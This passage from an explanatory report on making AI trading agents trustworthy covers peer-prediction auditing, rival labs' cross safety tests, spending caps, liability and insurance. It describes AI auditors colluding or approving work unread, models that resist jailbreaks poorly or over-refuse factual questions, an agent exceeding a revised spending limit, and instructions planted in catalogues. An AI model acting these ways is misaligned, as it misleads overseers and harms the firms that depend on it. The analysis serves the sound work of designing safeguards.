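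The method also needs a trusted organiser. A smart contract could do the calculations, but somebody has to supply the 85% and the 45%, and the auditors have to believe those figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past reviews. They also warn that the method may fail if a seller deliberately varies its service, because one buyer's experience then no longer predicts the next one's. An agent that updates between two auditors' tests could cause the same problem unintentionally.

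### When everyone approves everything

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no auditor gains by changing only her own behaviour. Unfortunately, everybody reporting "clean" without looking is also an equilibrium. In the example, each auditor then scores −0.34, much better than the −0.63 that honest auditors average. One who switched to "problem" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch.

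Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found that honest reporting typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium in peer prediction. For reports with two possible values, they adjusted the method so that it generally is. Under the method in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), auditors who all give the same empty report earn nothing, which makes that equilibrium unattractive but doesn't remove it. Both methods give auditors a good reason to settle on honest reporting but can't force them to.

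Peer prediction also fails if the other auditor's report has nothing to do with what the first auditor saw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for research in economic theory, explains that giving a fixed answer then pays at least as well as giving an honest one. One of the AI research methods it examines included an attempt to use peer prediction to get honest grades, which the method's own reviewer rejected.

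AI auditors could fall into a bad equilibrium without conspiring, because copies of one model tend to give the same answer. Making the auditors commit to their votes in advance doesn't prevent this, since they can match each other's votes without seeing them.

Auditors in TRUST can also profit by approving everything. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of the pieces of a model's reasoning are correct. If 80% are correct and the consensus is right, an auditor who approves every piece unread earns 4 units per vote under their payment scheme. An honest human auditor who errs 30% of the time earns 3.

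They propose planting known errors among the real work. Suppose one piece in 20 is a plant, and an auditor who approves a plant loses 100 units. The lazy auditor then loses 5 units per piece on average, which wipes out her earnings. An honest auditor who misses 30% of the plants loses 1.5 units per piece and still makes a profit. This is probably the most practical remedy, and it resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat. But somebody has to write the planted errors, keep them secret and know the right answers, so the panel again depends on a trusted party.

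Some evidence suggests that peer prediction can at least separate good AI evaluators from bad ones. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used it to score answers from three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and used a smaller model, Mistral 7B, as the expert. Across 85 subject areas, larger models got higher scores, and scores rose with accuracy. In theory, the method should work only for models trained with these scores as rewards, but it also worked for models that weren't. The French firm could use such scores to choose AI auditors without an answer key. The experiment compared average quality, though, and the models had no bribe to consider and no reason to collude.

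### Rivals that test each other

Competitors can form a much smaller panel without depositing any money. Each has its reputation at stake and a motive to look hard for the other's faults.

According to OpenAI (2025), the company and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but each still gave the other far less access than METR or Transluce later got.

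The results were mixed enough to be believable, though no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at keeping a password secret but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models also declined to answer factual questions up to 70% of the time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

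Comparing the two companies' models was harder. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had written while attacking OpenAI's own models, so the test may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. It had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so they no longer covered its latest model.

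Rivals also have more reasons to fall out than an auditor and her client. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month of publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms by using Claude while building new models. Rivals could also be too lenient, since two companies that expect to test each other every year could both gain by going easy. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a good result was earned or came from a lenient test.

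The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, so a rival can now test a model without a special agreement. For closer scrutiny, Anthropic turned to an outside body, METR, and in October 2025 published METR's review alongside the company's own assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

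Two competing sellers of bearings could copy the exchange by sending test buyers to each other's sales agents. Neither would have to reveal its lowest price or its agent's instructions, and each would know the tricks that bearing sellers use. The French firm should ask for the full transcripts to check that any reported trick really happened. It should not expect either seller to report a trick that both use.

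## Insurance, liability and limits on what an agent can lose

The French firm can't rule out a trick that every tester misses, but it can limit how much it would lose to one. If a bad purchase could cost at most €500, neither company would need to know much about the other's agent. For larger sums, a guarantor can promise in advance to cover the loss. A stranger then has to judge whether the guarantor can pay, which is usually easier than judging an agent.

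### Caps, permissions and approvals

The weekly limit on total spending suggested earlier would have stopped most of the ten €19,000 orders. With a limit of €40,000 a week, the payment network would accept the first two orders and refuse the third. The limit should apply to any seven days in a row, because if it reset every Monday, the agent could spend €40,000 on Sunday night and another €40,000 the next morning.

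The most the firm can lose is then the cap multiplied by the number of weeks before somebody notices. If the accounts department reviews purchases every four weeks, that is €160,000. A weekly review reduces it to €40,000 without any change to the agent.

Narrow permissions rule out some kinds of loss entirely. An agent that can send goods only to the firm's own warehouse can't have them delivered to a thief, even if a catalogue entry contains instructions to do so. Narrow permissions also make an agent less flexible, since one restricted to ten approved sellers can't buy from a cheaper eleventh.

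Human approval works as long as people can keep up. A manager who needs five minutes for each order can approve 96 in an eight-hour day if she does nothing else. Reid and colleagues therefore want firms to define which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the threshold had been €15,000, the manager would have seen ten nearly identical orders in a row and probably asked why.

None of this helps the seller, who worries about shipping the bearings and not being paid. Escrow protects both sides, because a third party holds the money until the bearings arrive. Holding €19,000 for 30 days costs about €94 at 6% annual interest, and somebody has to decide whether the delivery matches the order. A cancellation window gives the firm time, perhaps a day, to withdraw from a deal its agent should not have made. It also lets the firm cancel if steel prices fall during that time, so the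 seller may want a cancellation fee.

A limit also has to be checked when the agent pays. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent whose owner authorises $20,000 by mistake and corrects the figure to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so days later it closes a deal above the new limit. The owner's practical remedy is then the marketplace's dispute process. If the payment system had checked the current limit before releasing any money, the deal would have failed.

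### Who can impose which control

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can act on them. When several organisations share a set of rules, they distinguish the organisation that deploys an agent, the agreement that binds the participants, and the infrastructure their agents use. Applied to the bearings, the main controls on losses are:

| Who acts | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The deploying organisation | Narrow permissions, caps on spending and on the rate of actions, human approval | The French firm sets a weekly cap of €40,000 |
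| The agreement between the companies | Standards of conduct, a named arbitrator, rules of evidence, cancellation periods | Both companies accept that either can cancel within 24 hours |
| The shared infrastructure | Confirmation of terms by both agents, a delay before deals become final, binding commitments such as smart contracts | The marketplace makes both agents restate the quantity and price before it records a sale |

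The confirmation step would catch an order that one agent recorded as 4,000 bearings and the other as 40,000. But the step depends on both companies using words the same way. If the seller takes "delivery" to mean leaving the warehouse and the buyer takes it to mean reaching the factory, both agents can confirm the same terms and still disagree about when the goods count as delivered.

When the purchasing agent deals with a stranger outside any marketplace, there is no agreement and may be no shared infrastructure. The firm can rely only on the controls it places on its own agent. Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every counterpart as untrusted and to set a policy on which strangers the agent may deal with, for how much, and after what checks. They admit that the thresholds are hard to choose.

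### How AgentValve limits payments to strangers

A firm's own cap is the same no matter who receives the money. *AgentValve*, published in October 2026, proposes a protocol that turns the chains of trust described earlier into limits on payments. A payment goes through only if the links of trust between buyer and seller have enough unused capacity to cover it, and it ties up that capacity until the buyer reports how the deal went.

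Suppose the French firm trusts a steel merchant for €15,000. The firm and the merchant each trust a certain seller for €10,000, and the seller is dishonest. It creates four false companies and declares €1 million of trust in each of them. The firm's agent falls for all four:

| Attempted payment | Route | Room left on the firm's link to the seller | Room left on the merchant's link to the seller |
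|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 to the first false company | Through the seller | €0 | €10,000 |
| €6,000 to the second | Through the merchant, then the seller | €0 | €4,000 |
| €4,000 to the third | Through the merchant, then the seller | €0 | €0 |
| €1 to the fourth | None, so the protocol refuses it | €0 | €0 |

The total stops at €20,000, because every route to a false company must cross one of the two links from honest members to the dishonest seller, and those have room for €20,000 between them. In general:

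Honest members' money at risk at any moment ≤ total capacity of the links from honest to dishonest members

The bound covers all honest buyers together, so the merchant couldn't also lose €20,000. If a registry's scores instead allowed each well-rated account to receive €20,000, the seller could collect €200 million through 10,000 false accounts. In the researchers' simulated attacks, which used up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under two policies based on overall reputation, but stayed the same under AgentValve.

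But the bound applies only at a given moment, and a dishonest seller can raise it over time. If the firm reports that a €10,000 purchase went well, the protocol frees the room that the payment occupied and adds €10,000 to the firm's direct link with the seller. The seller could deliver honestly once to raise the total at risk from €20,000 to €30,000, then cheat. The protocol also treats silence as neutral, so if a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, it frees the room and the seller can take the same amount again.

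Dishonest buyers can also do damage by giving honest sellers bad reports, which permanently destroys the trust along the route. The researchers proved that this damage is limited:

Trust destroyed between honest members ≤ (longest permitted route − 1) × money the attackers have paid to honest members

If routes can have at most six links, attackers who have paid honest sellers €1,000 can destroy no more than €5,000 of trust.

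The protocol still relies on a set of founding members, called TrustRoots, to be honest. A new seller can buy an initial link from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. That is reasonable for a seller of €5 reports, but a new seller of bearings would have to pay €19,000 to receive its first €19,000 order this way.

The researchers tested the protocol on a local copy of Ethereum, using a network of 1,055 members and 1,628 links derived from real transactions. The links were small and scattered, and 44% of the test payments exceeded what the network could carry by any combination of routes, even though the payments were worth at most about $12. Only half of the payments went through even with the most generous settings. In an invented network of 8,192 members with six outgoing links each, 99% went through when the protocol could combine two routes of up to eight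 links. The design therefore needs a far denser web of trust than exists now.

Approving a payment over a direct link cost about 4 to 21 cents. That hardly matters for an order of bearings, but it would add between 17% and 88% to a typical 24-cent x402 payment. Approving a payment split over eight long routes would cost between $0.67 and $3.36.

### Who pays when the agent causes a loss

Suppose the disputed order for €38,000 has gone through and the seller has cut the bearings to size. The firm points out that its agent had a limit of €20,000, and the seller replies that nobody told it about the limit.

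The law usually starts with the organisation that deployed the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on India's Information Technology Act among other laws, concludes that an order placed by an agent binds the deployer if the agent was the deployer's instrument and acted within its authorised scope. A company that can configure, restrict and switch off an agent probably controls it in the legal sense. The firm and the seller would therefore argue mainly about whether the agent stayed within its scope, and the evidence would be the records of what the firm authorised.

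Courts have been reluctant to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, so suppliers may also be liable for their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites both cases, argues that deployers can no longer claim to be surprised by such harm, because published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions mean they ought to know about it.

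It is much less clear whether the firm could recover its loss from the US laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two routes that legal scholars have suggested. A court could hold a developer liable for a defective design, as it would the maker of a faulty machine, or it could make the developer give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. The paper notes that no established doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

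*Operational Agency* (2026) looks at agents that start other agents without asking. It argues that if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what those agents did, the developer can't escape liability by pointing out that the user failed to step in. This argument wouldn't help the French firm if it could have watched the whole negotiation and chose not to.

Europe has no special liability rules for such claims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't cover a manufacturer that bought too many bearings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because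 responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

### Accepting liability in advance

The two companies don't have to wait for the courts. The French firm could sign a statement that it will honour every order up to €50,000 that carries its agent's signature, whatever its internal limits.

With the signed promise, the seller needs to check a signature and the firm's credit instead of the agent's authority. Companies have been checking each other's credit for centuries. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the firm will disown an order, which would cost the seller €6,000 in shipping and unsold stock. Without the promise, the average loss is €120, so it would be worth spending up to that much to investigate the agent's authority. With the promise, the seller loses money only if the firm also fails to pay what it owes. If there is a 1% chance of that, the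 average loss drops to €1.20.

The promise also puts the loss on the firm, which can prevent it most easily because it can lower a cap in a minute. The seller can't change the purchasing agent.

But once the firm has accepted liability for the agent's orders, the seller has less reason to be careful, and a dishonest seller has more reason to trick the agent. The firm would want to exclude orders that the seller obtained by deceit, and somebody would have to decide whether inventing a rival customer counts as deceit. Accepting liability in advance is therefore a much better substitute for checks on the agent's authority than for checks on the seller's honesty.

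*The Agent Economy* compares three ways to assign liability in advance. The agent's creator or operator could bear it all, every agent could be required to carry insurance, or the agent could post a deposit. The paper recommends starting with operator liability and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. It objects that operator liability would lead operators to control their agents tightly, but a seller dealing with an unfamiliar agent would probably welcome that.

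A deposit covers losses only up to its own size, and an operator can go bankrupt. Insurance covers losses beyond that, up to the limit of the policy. Drivers, for example, can't assess the skill of the strangers they share the road with, but compulsory insurance means that a victim seldom depends on the savings of whoever hit them. Countries that require this insurance still test drivers.

### How an insurer prices an agent

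An insurer estimates how often something will go wrong and how much it will cost, then adds a margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty:

Premium = expected number of losses × average loss × (1 + margin)

Suppose the purchasing agent places 400 orders a year, one in 1,000 leads to a loss that the policy covers, and the average loss is €20,000. The expected cost is 0.4 × €20,000, or €8,000 a year, and with a 50% margin the annual premium is €12,000. If the weekly cap reduces the average loss to €8,000, the premium falls to €4,800, saving the firm €7,200 a year.

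An audit that halved the number of losses would save only another €2,400, so a €10,000 audit wouldn't pay for itself, though it would at a firm with ten times as many orders. Pricing therefore encourages firms to adopt cheap limits first and to pay for audits only for larger deployments, which seems about right.

All this depends on the insurer knowing the figures, and there isn't much history to learn from. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting in which it runs and how much its customers stand to lose. It notes that insurers already face sparse incident data when they cover cyberattacks.

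Insurance can also make the policyholder careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes who pays from who is responsible and why, and warns that insurance weakens the incentive to take care unless liability also depends on verified limits on the agent. An insurer could refuse to pay if the firm had switched off its weekly cap, or make the firm bear the first €5,000 of each loss.

### What AIUC-1 certification adds

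The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with AIUC-1, a technical standard for agents. According to a press release from Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that makes software for audit firms, the standard covers data protection, operational boundaries, attack resistance and error prevention. A test of operational boundaries might check whether the purchasing agent stays within its spending limit, and a test of attack resistance might plant hidden instructions in a catalogue.

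Outside firms carry out the assessments. The first was Schellman, which Desai runs, and the accounting firm Sensiba announced in November that it had become fully accredited (Sensiba, 2026). Sensiba says the standard changes every quarter to reflect new research and incidents.

In October 2026, AIUC and AICPA, the US accountants' institute, announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two complement each other because SOC 2 criteria barely cover how an agent behaves in a negotiation. AICPA is also consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

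The offering includes the quarterly retests that Desai mentions, but the certificate reflects the annual audit, so a seller should ask for the latest retest. The seller should also ask how the auditor checked each requirement, because a company can meet some of the safety and social harm requirements with documents alone.

The first certificates cover single companies' products. BlackLine describes itself as the first certified platform of its kind for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The French firm could get a similar certificate for its agent, but the certificate wouldn't cover the catalogue server or the seller's agent. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1 discusses a tamper-evident log shared by several parties within one organisation, and they think the idea could extend to an environment that several organisations share.

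### Which losses insurers cover now

Many businesses probably don't know whether their existing insurance policies cover an agent's mistakes. Rosanes (2026) warned in July, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, that insurers didn't design conventional policies with agents in mind and that disputes might already be forming.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has produced AI exclusions, and their use is spreading. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms, covering cases that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

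Other insurers are adding AI cover. CFC wrote AI explicitly into its intellectual property policy in September, as part of a rollout announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). *Acting with AI* also lists an AI liability product from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. But much of the risk is still spread across cyber, professional, directors' and general liability policies (Snape, 2026, *Does AI need its own insurance market?*). An agent's mistake could therefore lead to a dispute between several insurers.

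*Acting with AI* suggests which insurance policies might cover the failures. Professional liability would cover bad advice from an agent, and product liability would cover harm from an agent that works much like an independent contractor. An agent whose behaviour gradually drifts may need an AI-specific addition to the policy.

The ten orders for bearings show how easily a firm could buy the wrong policy. Liability insurance pays for harm to others, but the French firm harmed only itself when it spent €190,000 on bearings it didn't need, so it would have to have a policy that covers its own losses. If the sales agent had lied, the firm could claim against the seller, but the seller's insurer would probably refuse to pay for deliberate fraud.

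### Insurers need auditors too

A low insurance premium may mean that the agent is safe, but it may also mean that the insurer wants customers or that the policy excludes most of what could go wrong. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's blog post about AIUC's latest funding, therefore goes too far in arguing that "the premium becomes the audit". An insurer that wants an accurate price still needs someone to examine the agent, with all the problems of access and outdated results described earlier.

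Insurance does make one of those problems much easier, because only the insurer has to accept the auditor. The Brazilian seller can ignore the French auditor's report and check whether the policy names the seller as someone the insurer will pay, what it excludes, how much it covers, and whether the insurer is solvent. Financial regulators already supervise insurers' solvency, so strangers should find it easier to judge a policy than an auditor's report.

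The insurer also has a better reason to want an accurate audit than a company that pays for its own, because the insurer pays the claims if it misses a fault. Ghanem gives his top grade for control to auditors appointed and paid by a party such as an insurer. The incentive is weaker if the insurer also earns money from certificates, or if its exclusions are so broad that it would rarely have to pay.

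### When one fault hits every policyholder

An insurer can promise more than it holds in cash because its customers don't usually all have accidents in the same year. Agents that run on one model might. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 purchasing agents, and each has a 1% chance of a €100,000 loss during the year:

| | Losses are independent | One shared fault causes all the losses |
|---|---|---|
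| Average cost per year | €1 million | €1 million |
| Typical year | About 10 losses | No losses |
| Bad year | More than 20 losses, less than 0.2% of the time | 1,000 losses, 1% of the time |
| Money needed to pay in all but the rarest years | €2 million | €100 million |

If keeping that money available costs the insurer 8% a year, independent losses add €160 to each premium and the shared fault adds €8,000. The average loss per agent is only €1,000, so few firms would buy the policy at that price.

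The insurer could instead limit what it pays for any single event to €10 million. The policy would look sound in other years, but in the bad year, when every firm needed it, each would receive only €10,000 towards a loss of €100,000.

The shared fault could be a model update that makes every agent accept "final" offers too early, or a poisoned tool that many agents use. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for agents in 72 hours. Every agent that reads the same page is exposed to the same attack. They also note that no operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that there is no agreement on who would have the legal authority to try.

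An insurer can spread its risk by limiting how many of its customers use one model or tool. But in Kohli's study, judges built on models from different companies still shared many errors, which suggests that this would help less than it appears to. The insurer may also struggle to find out which models a policyholder's suppliers use. Firm spending caps help more reliably because they reduce the loss from every agent, even when all of them fail together. If each agent in the example could lose only €10,000, the worst year would cost €10 million.

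### Harms that money doesn't repair

Compensation works well for bearings because the firm can buy more of them. But if the purchasing agent reveals the firm's highest price to a supplier, cancelling the order doesn't undo the disclosure. Reid and colleagues call this irreversibility across a boundary, meaning that the sender has no control over what happens to data once it has reached another organisation. Preventive limits, such as keeping the price ceiling in a separate program that the agent can't read, are more useful here than any insurance policy.

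The same is true of physical harm. If the agent buys cheaper bearings that fail in a hospital lift, paying the injured people doesn't undo their injuries. Some failures could also cause losses too large for any insurance policy and all the responsible company's assets to cover.

Sometimes the victims are outsiders who never learn that they have a claim. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no way to communicate with each other. If sales agents for bearings learned to keep prices high in the same way, they would all stay within their permissions. The French firm would pay more, but the sellers would earn more and have no loss to report to their insurers.
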